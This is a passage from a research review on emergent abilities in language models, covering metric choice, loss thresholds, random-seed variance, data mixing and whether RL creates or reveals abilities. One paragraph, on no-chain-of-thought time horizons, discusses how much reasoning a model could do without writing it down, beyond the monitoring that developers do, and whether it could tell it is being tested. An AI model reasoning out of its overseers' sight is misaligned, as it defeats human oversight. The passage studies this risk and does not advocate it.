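These experiments show that a harsh metric alone can produce a curve like the published ones, but not that this is how the published ones arose, since a real change in a language model could give the same curve. The paper similarly concedes that some abilities might appear abruptly while the jumps in others come from the metric.

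### Tokens that are not independent

The derivation assumes that a model's errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but say the approximation still gives curves like the observed ones.

When a model samples an answer, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the correct tokens before it. This is true whether or not errors are independent, so the independence assumption matters less for exact match than it seems to. The simplification is to use the same probability, p, for every token.

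Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that this simplification fails for long answers, because only about 5–10% of tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, depend on distant context. The rest, they argue, become almost certain as the text builds up. If a model has a 1% chance of error on each of 100 tokens, it gets the whole answer right 37% of the time. If only nine of the tokens carry that risk, it does so 91% of the time.

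Arbuzov and colleagues assembled this account from other researchers' results and have not measured all its parts on one benchmark. The account is plausible for essays and long explanations, where p^L would greatly overestimate the model size needed for success. It is less relevant to short sums, where every digit must be correct and measured accuracy fell roughly geometrically with length.

### Whether edit distance measures arithmetic

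Berti and colleagues also doubt that edit distance measures a model's arithmetic ability well. The sum 4237 + 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 gets only one token wrong but is off by 7,000.

Defenders of partial credit often argue that some wrong answers are numerically closer to the right one than others, but edit distance does not measure numerical closeness. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* suggests that 376 is a much more accurate answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34. By edit distance, though, 376 is no better than 978, since each differs from the right answer, 378, by one digit.

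Miranda's defence is that school exams give partial credit to a student who forgets to carry a one. In the sum above, forgetting the first carry gives 9714, which also has one wrong digit. A teacher would prefer 9714 to 2724 because it comes from a sound method with an understandable slip, but both answers have the same edit distance from the correct one.

This objection barely weakens the argument about sharpness, which only requires edit distance to show that the models were getting more digits right before they got whole answers right. However, a falling edit distance does not prove that a model is gradually learning to add, because a model could lower its edit distance just by learning to get the last digit right, which requires no carrying.

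### Jumps that remain under graded metrics

In their 2022 survey, Wei and colleagues had already considered whether exact match caused the sudden jumps. They took three BIG-bench tasks with written answers and plotted performance under every metric the benchmark offered, including BLEU and ROUGE, which reward overlapping words and phrases, and BLEURT, which uses a trained model to rate how similar two texts are. Performance jumped on all three tasks under every metric.

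Schaeffer and colleagues answer that giving partial credit does not make a metric gradual. BLEU combines the match rates for sequences of one, two, three and four words, and a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero. The sentence "hello there general" gets zero when compared with itself, because it contains no four-word sequence. In simulations, BLEU and the version of ROUGE used in BIG-bench both fell sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%.

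The metric argument assumes that the loss falls smoothly, so it cannot explain away a jump on a task where the loss bends too. Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* gives the example of converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, one of the tasks on which LaMDA's loss has a kink near the jump in the score. This evidence is limited because it comes from one model family with a single training run at each size.

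Wei also cites tasks on which scores fall over several model sizes and then rise sharply. Steady improvement in p cannot explain this pattern, because in the simple model exact match always rises when p rises. The models must have got worse at producing the right answer before they got better, though the recovery need not have been sudden.

Wei's further example, chain-of-thought prompting, is less persuasive, because a method can go from harmful to helpful when the smooth curves for performance with and without it cross.

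Later experiments have produced stronger cases. Du and colleagues found jumps that remained under the Brier score, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that runs differing only in their random seed can fall into separate clusters of success and failure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Part of its evidence concerns sudden changes during a single training run, which do not directly contradict Schaeffer and colleagues' claim about models of different sizes.

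Schaeffer and colleagues made a weaker claim in the published paper than in the preprint. In April 2023 they described metric choice as "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, but in the NeurIPS version they described it as "possibly responsible for some" of them.

### When only a complete answer is useful

Wei's main reply is that exact match often measures what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but it is still wrong, and any rule for partial credit would be arbitrary.

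Windows on Theory extends this point to reasoning, where a model must complete many steps and one mistake can ruin the result. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it succeeds on 1% of attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds on 12%, at 95% on 36% and at 99% on 82%. A user would see a nearly useless model become useful, although its reliability on each step rose by only 19 percentage points.

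When the task dictates the metric, it is misleading to call the jump a product of the researcher's choices. For example, a program with one wrong character may not run at all. The jump in usefulness is real, but it does not require a sudden change inside the model, so Wei and Schaeffer can both be right.

Schaeffer and colleagues do not rule out this view. They say the best metric may depend on human preferences, and that they know of no study of whether people's judgments of quality have thresholds.

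### From explaining a jump to predicting one

The argument is much weaker as evidence that jumps can be predicted. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". In Quanta Magazine, Koyejo called the transitions "much more predictable than people give it credit for". But the researchers smoothed the curves after the larger models existed, and did not test whether they could forecast a larger model's exact-match score from smaller models. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected in the Quanta article that the paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show a sudden improvement, or when.

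Wei accepts that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it could predict the metric people care about, but when he wrote his reply, he had seen no substantial evidence that any could. He noted that OpenAI could predict some measures of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, while nobody could predict some other abilities even from models trained with half the compute.

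The formula suggests a way to measure weak models with fewer questions. Estimating an exact-match score of 0.03% to within about 10% takes roughly 300,000 questions. If errors are independent, a tester can get the same precision from about 2,000 five-token questions by measuring the per-token accuracy, p, and raising it to the fifth power. Small models' answers can therefore contain information about their ability that an ordinary test doesn't show.

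Forecasting from that information is harder, because long answers magnify errors. Suppose a forecaster expects a larger model to have p = 0.90 and the true value is 0.85. For a five-token answer, the predicted score is 59% and the real one is 44%. For 20 tokens, the figures are 12% and 4%, so the forecast is about three times the real score. The forecaster also has to assume that the loss on the task will keep following its past trend, and the kink in the phonetic-spelling task shows that it may not.

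By September 2024, Schaeffer was more reserved, saying in a podcast interview, Imbue's *Rylan Schaeffer, Stanford* (2024), that "the jury is definitely still out" on whether the changes in models are abrupt. He described the paper's main lesson as practical: anyone who wants to predict a model's capabilities has to consider together how the model improves, the metric and the amount of test data.

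## Experiments that train many models under controlled conditions

Most early scaling curves had one training run per model size, and the training data often changed with the size. Several research groups have since trained their own models, changing one thing at a time. Some of the jumps they found still appear under graded metrics, but few happen at a fixed model size.

### Scores plotted against loss

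Du and colleagues trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The largest run used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the largest GPT-3 model took to train. During each run, they saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) about every 43 billion tokens. They tested the checkpoints on twelve tasks and plotted the scores against pre-training loss instead of model size.

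On eight of the tasks, including trivia, reading comprehension and everyday reasoning, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, and then began to rise. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, the GSM8K math problems and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. The curves of the three models overlapped, so model size made no visible difference at a given loss. The team also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and all of them stayed close to guessing on the same four tasks.

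Du and colleagues therefore proposed a new definition, in which an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This helps to explain why thresholds in model size move, because a developer can reach the same loss with a large model and little data or with a smaller model and more data. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, for example, a loss of 2.2 requires 6.6 billion parameters with 100 billion training tokens, but 1.7 billion parameters with a trillion tokens. Losses measured on different texts or with different tokenizers are not comparable, so these sizes are only an illustration, and other developers cannot use 2.2 as a threshold for their own models.

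To test the argument about metrics, the researchers re-scored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability the model gave to the correct option. This graded measure also improved only once the loss fell below a threshold. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but until the loss reached the threshold it was no better than 0.75, the score for blind guessing.

The result is good evidence that graded metrics do not always remove a threshold. It is weaker evidence of a sudden change, because the scores climb gradually once the loss is below 2.2. Du and colleagues tried the graded metrics only on the two multiple-choice exams, so the flat stretch on GSM8K could still come from exact-match scoring.

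Scores on RACE, a reading test with a multiple-choice format similar to that of the exams, improved from the start. This suggests that the bend on the exams doesn't mark the point where models learn to answer with a letter. Du and colleagues think the tests differ in difficulty, since MMLU requires the model to know the subject already, while RACE supplies the passage that a question is about.

### Equal perplexity, unequal ability

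The finding that models with equal loss have equal ability applies to models trained on the same text, and it can fail badly when the training data differ. Lourie and colleagues rely on this finding in *Small-Scale Experiments* and cite evidence that, with the same data, it holds across different architectures and tokenizers.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) took models trained mostly on English and trained them further on another language. They trained one version of each model on the new language alone and another on a mix in which English made up a fifth of the tokens. They then measured perplexity on text in the new language and accuracy on multiple-choice tests in that language.

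| Model and new language | Perplexity, with English | Perplexity, without | Accuracy, with English | Accuracy, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Basque | 3.35 | 3.58 | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Llama 2 13B, Basque | 2.82 | 2.79 | 42.5% | 35.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Basque | 1.52 | 1.48 | 49.4% | 46.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, Indonesian | 3.25 | 3.05 | 30.8% | 26.9% |

In the last three rows, the version without English predicts the new language slightly better but scores lower on the tests. The two 7-billion-parameter Basque models had very similar perplexity throughout training, but the accuracy of the one with English rose by eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other's never rose sharply.

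The cause seems to be that the models trained without English lost much of their in-context learning. Elhady and colleagues tested this with puzzles that contain no instructions, such as several lists of three numbers, each followed by its largest member, and then a new list. The original Llama 2 7B solved 45% of them. The Basque-only version fell almost to zero in the first few steps of training and ended at 20%, while the version with English ended at 43%. Since the Basque tests also used solved examples in the prompt, a model could learn a good deal of Basque and still do poorly on them. Adding English during only the first tenth of training worked about as well as adding it throughout, so the damage happens early, long before the accuracy curves separate.

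Even models trained on the same data could have similar perplexity but different abilities. In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama 2 13B on Basque alone, but repeatedly averaged its parameters with their earlier values to make them change more slowly. Its perplexity was 2.71, close to the 2.79 of the ordinary Basque-only model, but its accuracy was six points higher.

These experiments don't refute Du and colleagues, who trained their models from scratch and measured loss on the whole mixture. Perplexity on Basque text alone may not show that a model has lost a more general skill. *BLOOM+1* (2022) had already described a similar mismatch in Russian, where fully retrained models had lower perplexity than models adapted with small add-on modules, but did worse on two tests at the larger sizes. A loss threshold is therefore useful for comparing models within one training project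 but much less useful for comparing models from different projects, which also makes perplexity hard to use as a measure in policy.

### Different seeds, different scaling curves

Du's three large models were each trained only once, and the result of a training run depends partly on its random seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues measured this dependence by training small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, from scratch on two tasks. In one, the model counts up from one number to another. In the other, it adds two long numbers, writing the answer backwards and using labels that show which digits belong together. For each model size, the researchers repeated the training 250 times for counting and 200 times for addition.

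The test problems were longer than any in the training data. For example, the addition models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. A model could do this only if it had learned a method that works at any length, or at least at lengths somewhat beyond those in its training data.

At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one of low accuracy and one of high, so the shape of a scaling curve depended on chance. On the counting task, with the same data and settings, one seed produced a curve with a sudden jump and another produced a nearly straight line.

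A simple example shows how this works. Suppose failed runs score 5% and successful runs score 90%, and the chance of success rises from 0.3 at one model size to 0.7 at the next. The average over many runs rises from 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 5 = 30.5% to 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 5 = 64.5%. But a researcher who trains only one model of each size will see one of these results:

| Smaller model | Larger model | Probability | What the chart shows |
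|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 49% | A sudden new ability |
| 5% | 5% | 21% | No ability at either size |
| 90% | 90% | 21% | The ability at both sizes |
| 90% | 5% | 9% | An ability lost with size |

Almost half of such researchers would report a leap of 85 points, although the chance of success rose by only 40 percentage points. Two models of the smaller size would differ by 85 points 42% of the time, so the same difference can appear without any change in size.

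The addition results followed this pattern. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score rose more gradually. The share of runs that scored above 20% and the average score of those runs also rose more gradually, apart from one step between two and three layers.

Models still needed a minimum size to succeed. One-layer models counted almost perfectly at the lengths they were trained on, but none learned to count much further, however wide the researchers made them. On addition, a cluster of highly successful runs appeared abruptly once the network had three layers. Zhao and colleagues call this point the minimum capacity for the task, and it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. If larger language models behave the same way, thresholds estimated from one run per size will often overstate the size that an ability requires.

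The counting task also produced a U-shaped curve, in which average accuracy fell and then rose as the networks became wider. The successful runs improved steadily, and the dip came from a temporary fall in the chance of success. This could explain the dips that researchers have seen on some language-model benchmarks.

### Clusters that remain under loss

Exact-match scoring might have created the two clusters, so Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a graded measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer. A failed answer may have only a few wrong tokens, which an average would hide. The addition runs still formed two clusters. The failed counting runs were more spread out but still formed a visible separate hump at the sizes where failure was most common.

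The team then looked for clusters on MMLU. Training hundreds of large models from scratch would have been too expensive, so they started from Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They gave the last attention layer and the output layer new random weights, then trained the whole model further on different mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture.

When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training data, most runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored close to zero. At 10%, the runs split into one group near zero and another at 25% or more. Above 20%, every run scored at about the level of guessing or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached the guessing level on the 10% mixture, as one would expect if a larger model needs fewer examples. Its runs did split on mixtures with less MMLU data, but the team had only 20 runs for each of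 those mixtures.

The split in the smaller model at 10% remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from the closest distribution with a single peak, gave p < 0.001. This means that a distribution with one peak would produce such a split less than once in a thousand tries. The general training loss of the same runs formed a single smooth peak, so the split does not come from some runs training badly overall.

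Guessing on MMLU gives 25%, so a model that scores near zero is failing to produce a valid option. The main difference between the clusters is therefore whether a model can answer in the required format, rather than how much law or chemistry it knows. Qwen2.5 could already answer in this format before the researchers overwrote its last layers, so the experiment measures the role of luck in relearning an ability more than in acquiring one for the first time.

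An experiment on grammar avoids this problem because its models were trained from scratch. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, with 80 seeds for each setting. Every training example fit two rules, one that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and one that moves the main auxiliary verb. The rules differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The first gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", and the second gives the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" In one setting, most of the six-layer models followed the correct rule every time, while some never did. Most three-layer models scored around 70%, which suggests they had learned neither rule properly. The clusters again remained when the team measured loss.

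These results contradict the strong form of Schaeffer's argument, in which a better metric turns every jump into a smooth curve. They also contradict the idea that an ability appears at a critical size, since models of the same size can end up in either cluster. The probability of success changes smoothly with size, but researchers can only see this if they train many models. In the example with clusters at 5% and 90%, they would need about 60 runs at each size to estimate the average score with a standard error of five points.

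### The timing of new abilities

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) later repeated the test on fully pre-trained language models in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia, an open family of models with many saved checkpoints, and examined five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each, on simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence.

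Some of the smaller models never learned the repetition task, but all ten models learned it at both 160 and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied by seed. In the runs that Baherwani and colleagues plotted, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

Probability is a graded measure, so this is further evidence that all-or-nothing scoring does not cause every jump. It is not conclusive on its own, because a chart of probabilities can look flat while the loss improves substantially. If the probability of the right token rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, for example, the loss on it falls by 4.6 nats, but the chart barely changes. The study's strongest contribution is the variation between seeds, which does not depend on how the results are plotted.

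The order in which abilities appear is more regular than the timing. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports on six model sizes with three seeds each. The point at which a model learned a hard task typically varied by 300 to 3,600 training steps between seeds, but with every seed, models learned easy tasks early and hard tasks late. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares the order of learning in 36 pairs of models and finds an average correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean identical orders.

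That high figure depends on counting a task as learned when accuracy reaches 50%. If a task instead counts as learned when a model reaches half of its own best score, the average correlation falls to 0.53. A forecaster could therefore reasonably guess which of two abilities will reach a useful level first, but could predict less reliably when either will start to improve.

### Facts that small models do not learn

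Model size matters more directly in experiments on memory. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, invented biographies for 320,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They mixed these into web text, trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, and had the models complete sentences about the people.

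For any given mixture of training data, the small models memorized almost nothing, but above a certain size, accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%. This threshold was lower when biographies made up more of the data.

The share of biographies in the training data also had a threshold. Models with 70 million parameters averaged 0.4% accuracy when the share was 20%, 7% when it was 30%, and 58% when it was 45%. More training barely helped below the threshold. At a 20% share, a model of this size still remembered almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. The jump also appeared in the loss on the biographies, so exact-match scoring did not cause it.

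Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for limited capacity in the model. Suppose the first unit of capacity used for web text lowers the total loss by 10 points, and further units lower it by 8, 6, 4 and 2, because the most useful patterns come first. Each unit used for biographies lowers the loss by 5, because every biography is equally common. A model with three units gets the lowest loss by using all of them for web text. A larger model does best by using every unit after the third for biographies until it has stored them all. If biographies made up a larger share of the data, so that each unit used for them lowered the loss by 7 instead of 5, the switch would come after two units.

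The theory suggests that deleting some of the facts from the training data can help a model learn more. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies. When the researchers kept 56% of them and showed each one more often, accuracy rose to 40%. When they kept 62.5%, each biography was again too rare, and accuracy fell back to nearly zero.

These jumps are sharp but also predictable. According to the theory, the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is proportional to

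1 / M^(α+1)

where M is the model's capacity and α is the exponent in the scaling law for web text. The theory predicted an exponent of 1.28 and the experiments gave 1.15. With the measured value, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. The team found a similar trend in Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, using the number of visits to a Wikipedia page as a rough guide to how often its facts appear in training data. The slope differed between the three families, so someone would have to measure it afresh for each one.

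Accuracy varied much less between random seeds here than in the arithmetic experiments. Over three seeds, its standard deviation was never more than about three points. This is probably because a test of 320,000 biographies averages over many separate facts, whereas a model either has a general method for adding long numbers or does not.

Real training data also contain facts of very different frequencies, and each would cross its threshold at a different model size. Total knowledge could therefore grow smoothly even if a model learns each fact abruptly. Gu and colleagues make the same point about their own results, and expect such jumps to be less visible in a varied collection like Wikipedia. They also warn developers against choosing training data by testing it on small models, since a source useless to a small model may help a large one.

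### From controlled experiments to frontier training

Target material makes up a much larger share of the training data in controlled experiments than in ordinary pre-training. The biographies made up between a tenth and nearly half of the data in the main experiments, and MMLU questions made up a tenth of the mixture that split Qwen2.5. Wikipedia supplied less than 0.1% of the training tokens for OLMo 2, a family of open models. A frontier model has far more capacity, but it also has to learn thousands of abilities at once from data whose composition the developer may not fully know. The experiments show that competition for capacity can cause a jump, but not which abilities compete in a model of that size.

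Experiments on small models may also overstate the role of chance. Lourie and colleagues tried random combinations of training settings and found that 7.9% came close to the best possible loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. They varied the training settings, not the random seeds, but the result fits the evidence from Pythia that larger models succeed more reliably.

On broad tests, the choice of seed seems to matter little even in models of moderate size. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds at 3 billion parameters. If one seed scored 5% on a task and another scored 90%, that difference alone would shift an average of 20 tasks by more than four points. The seeds therefore probably did not differ this much on any task, unless several differences cancelled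 out. But three seeds are too few to catch a rare failure, and the tasks that researchers usually average may not include abilities that matter for safety.

Larger models can still change abruptly during training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo 3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on prompts that contain a misleading pattern. In one test, the solved examples are subtractions and additions whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, and the next question is 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern answers 4, while one that does the arithmetic answers 8.

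The 32-billion-parameter model got 81% of such questions right after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its performance on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable during pre-training. The swings remained when the researchers compared the probabilities of the right and wrong answers. Averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. Larger models were steadier on easy versions of these tests but showed the same swings on harder ones.

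This differs from emergence with size, and ordinary users would rarely write such trick prompts. But it shows that the choice of checkpoint can matter as much as the choice of seed. A researcher who had only the middle checkpoint would conclude that a model of this size cannot do the task. The differences can also carry over into finished agents. Wen and colleagues gave the same further training in mathematics to two checkpoints, one that had done well on their tests and one that had done badly. The first then scored 36% on a set of graduate-level science questions and the second 30%, although the second had seen more data.

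Wen and colleagues suggest that general methods and shallow patterns compete for capacity, as facts and web text do in Gu's experiments, and that the most recent training data determine which one prevails. They have good evidence against some alternatives, such as ordinary step-to-step noise, but their explanation remains a hypothesis for models of this size.

Researchers cannot settle these questions by repeating frontier training runs with many seeds. Training Du's 32-billion-parameter model took 20 days on 2,048 processors, so 80 repetitions on the same machines would take more than four years. Developers of much larger models usually have only one result at each size. If a model lacks an ability, they cannot tell from that result alone whether the model was too small, the data contained too few examples or the run was unlucky.

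## Experiments on whether prompting and further training create or reveal abilities

Few researchers can afford to repeat a large pre-training run, but many can prompt an existing model differently or train it further. Prompting doesn't change the parameters, so if a better prompt makes a model succeed, its existing parameters and the text of the prompt were enough. Further training does change the parameters, which makes a later success harder to interpret. The model may have learned something new, or it may now do reliably what it used to do only rarely. *Elicitation* means finding the prompts, tools or training that bring out what a model can already do.

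### Removing the solved examples

Most of the abilities in the 2022 survey came from prompts with solved examples. Berti and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues (2023) tested four model families without such examples on 22 tasks: GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon. The models did only slightly better than guessing and showed emergent abilities on only two tasks: Hindu Knowledge, which tests memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests grammar. Lu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning explains the other apparent emergent abilities, and that instruction tuning raises scores without producing genuine reasoning.

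If they are right, many of the jumps in the survey reflect a single ability, learning from examples in the prompt, which larger models have and smaller ones lack. But removing the examples shows only that the models depended on them. An example may show a model how to do a task, or it may only make clear that the user wants an answer rather than another question.

Part of this claim does not hold for later models. Today's agents do well even though users rarely give them solved examples. Berti and colleagues point to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 96.4% on the GSM8K math problems, and o3, which scored 87.7% on GPQA Diamond. The claim about reasoning is also hard to defend now that agents have helped solve open problems in mathematics. In-context learning could still explain the older models' abilities. Today's agents have had far more post-training, which may have taught them to do from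 a plain instruction what earlier models could do only with examples.

### Removing the written reasoning

A tester can also stop a model from writing out its reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), before it answers. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff did this with prompts and limits on the output format. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks and then computed time horizons by METR's method.

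GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes. The horizon has doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. Some of the human times were measured and others were estimated by Claude Opus 4.7, so the team also measured difficulty by the smallest number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini needed to solve each question. On that scale, GPT-5.5 reached about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time was 437 days. This scale does not use human times, so the similar doubling time makes it less likely that errors in those times produced the trend.

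METR's horizons for recent agents are many hours long. The tasks are different, so the gap does not exactly measure the effect of written reasoning, but Ward and colleagues attribute most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. Testing a current model only on immediate answers would badly underestimate its abilities.

Three minutes is a lower bound, because models trained to reason in writing may do unusually badly when forced to answer at once, and better prompts might raise the figure. The limit matters because developers check models' written reasoning for dangerous plans, and they cannot check what a model does not write down. Ward and colleagues think three minutes may be enough for a model to judge whether it is being tested, but probably not for complex long-term plotting. Their median trend reaches about 25 minutes by 2030. These figures describe how much reasoning models could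 do unseen, and are not evidence that models hide any.

### Repeated attempts and the effect of reinforcement learning

The jump in scores that came with reasoning models left open whether reinforcement learning had taught them anything new. Researchers have tried to find out by giving the model many attempts at each problem, before and after the training. Their measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

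pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@64 of about 96% on that problem. Pass@k with a large k therefore measures which problems a model can solve at all, while pass@1 measures how reliably it solves them.

Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time, and after training it solves 80 of them half the time but never solves the other 20.

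| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 5% | 40% |
| pass@64 | 96% | 80% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported this pattern in real models. They compared models on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning in which software checks the final answer. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

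Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce. They also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model trained by distillation, in which it learns from a stronger model's written solutions, stayed ahead of its base model at every k, as one would expect if the teacher's solutions contained methods the student lacked.

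A smaller study, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), reports similar results. It examines 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but they were not very hard for it, since a single attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time on average. In another experiment, most of the early gain came from putting answers in the expected format. A further 2,000 training steps then raised accuracy from 30% to 41% even when the scoring ignored format.

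### Lucky answers and cut-off answers

With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer by luck. Answers on AIME, a US mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that a base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. It proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if the reasoning is also correct, as judged by another model.

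Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the solutions to the hardest problems that the base model solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems from GSM8K and for five of six from AIME. Six problems are too few to rule out guessing on AIME. But the base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where a program is unlikely to pass all its tests by luck, so guessing cannot explain the whole pattern.

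Limits on answer length can also distort the comparison, because testers count unfinished answers as wrong. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, found that a limit of 8,000 tokens cut off 31% of one base model's answers but only 12% of its trained version's. The base model never overtook the trained one under that limit, but clearly did on the same problems when the limit was 32,000. Part of the trained model's apparent lead under the shorter limit therefore came from its shorter answers.

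Yang also questioned whether the published crossings were larger than chance would produce. The estimates of pass@64 and pass@65 use the same attempts, so a few unlucky problems can push a long stretch of the curve below zero. Yang reanalyzed nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Only one crossing passed a test that covered the whole curve, and it passed narrowly. None passed after correction for the number of comparisons. The losses may still be real, because the tests were often too small to detect them. By Yang's estimate, one comparison with 1,000 problems and 256 attempts at each had only a 21% chance of detecting a loss of the expected size.

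### Problems that the original model never solved

If reinforcement learning only sharpens existing abilities, it should not help a model with problems it cannot already solve. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RL Grokking Recipe* with puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game about building factories that sort robots. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen it in pre-training. Before reinforcement learning, their 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

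Ordinary training with all-or-nothing rewards failed because there were no successes to reinforce. The researchers then rewarded programs for each test they passed, and later switched to all-or-nothing rewards. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model wrote a fully correct program less than 1% of the time. Its success rate then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

With zero successes in 12,800 attempts, the original success rate was probably below about 0.03%. Even if the model had a tiny chance of writing a correct program, nobody would have got reliable solutions by asking it repeatedly. This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can, for practical purposes, add an ability. The success rate also jumped while the model size stayed fixed. The result depended on giving partial credit during training, which is easy for programs with many tests and much harder for a proof or a research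 plan.

According to Sun and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2025) had already found gains on puzzles where the base model did poorly, using ProRL, a method that trains for much longer than usual. In *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) suggest why the length of training might matter. In their analysis, the expected change in an option's score is proportional to the probability that the model already gives it. At first, the score of an option the model almost never tries barely changes, while that of a common and fairly good option rises quickly. Once the common option has little room left to grow, occasional successes with the rare one can start to shift probability toward it. Early training would then narrow the range of problems a model can solve, and later training would widen it.

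Experiments with fully known training data help reconcile the two sides. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pre-trained small models only on artificial arithmetic problems with two to ten operations, and gave credit only when every reasoning step was correct. Reinforcement learning on problems of this length raised pass@1 on them but not pass@128. Reinforcement learning on slightly longer problems, with 11 to 14 operations, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Training on problems far too hard for the model worked much less well.

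The models also needed some exposure to a subject during pre-training. When the researchers put the same arithmetic into a different kind of story, reinforcement learning carried the skill over if that kind of story made up 1% of the pre-training data, but not if it made up 0.1% or less. Yue's mathematics tests probably resemble problems that pre-training had covered well, and Sun's puzzles used a new language but had a partial-credit reward that made them learnable. Both results therefore fit Zhang and colleagues' findings, although those findings came from models with only 100 million parameters.

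### Combining skills the model already has

A model may have every skill a task needs and still fail to combine them. In *Primitives and Paths* (2026), researchers taught a model two functions, f and g, but never the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then helped it learn the combination. Because the model already knew f and g but had to learn to combine them, neither "revealed" nor "created" describes the result well.

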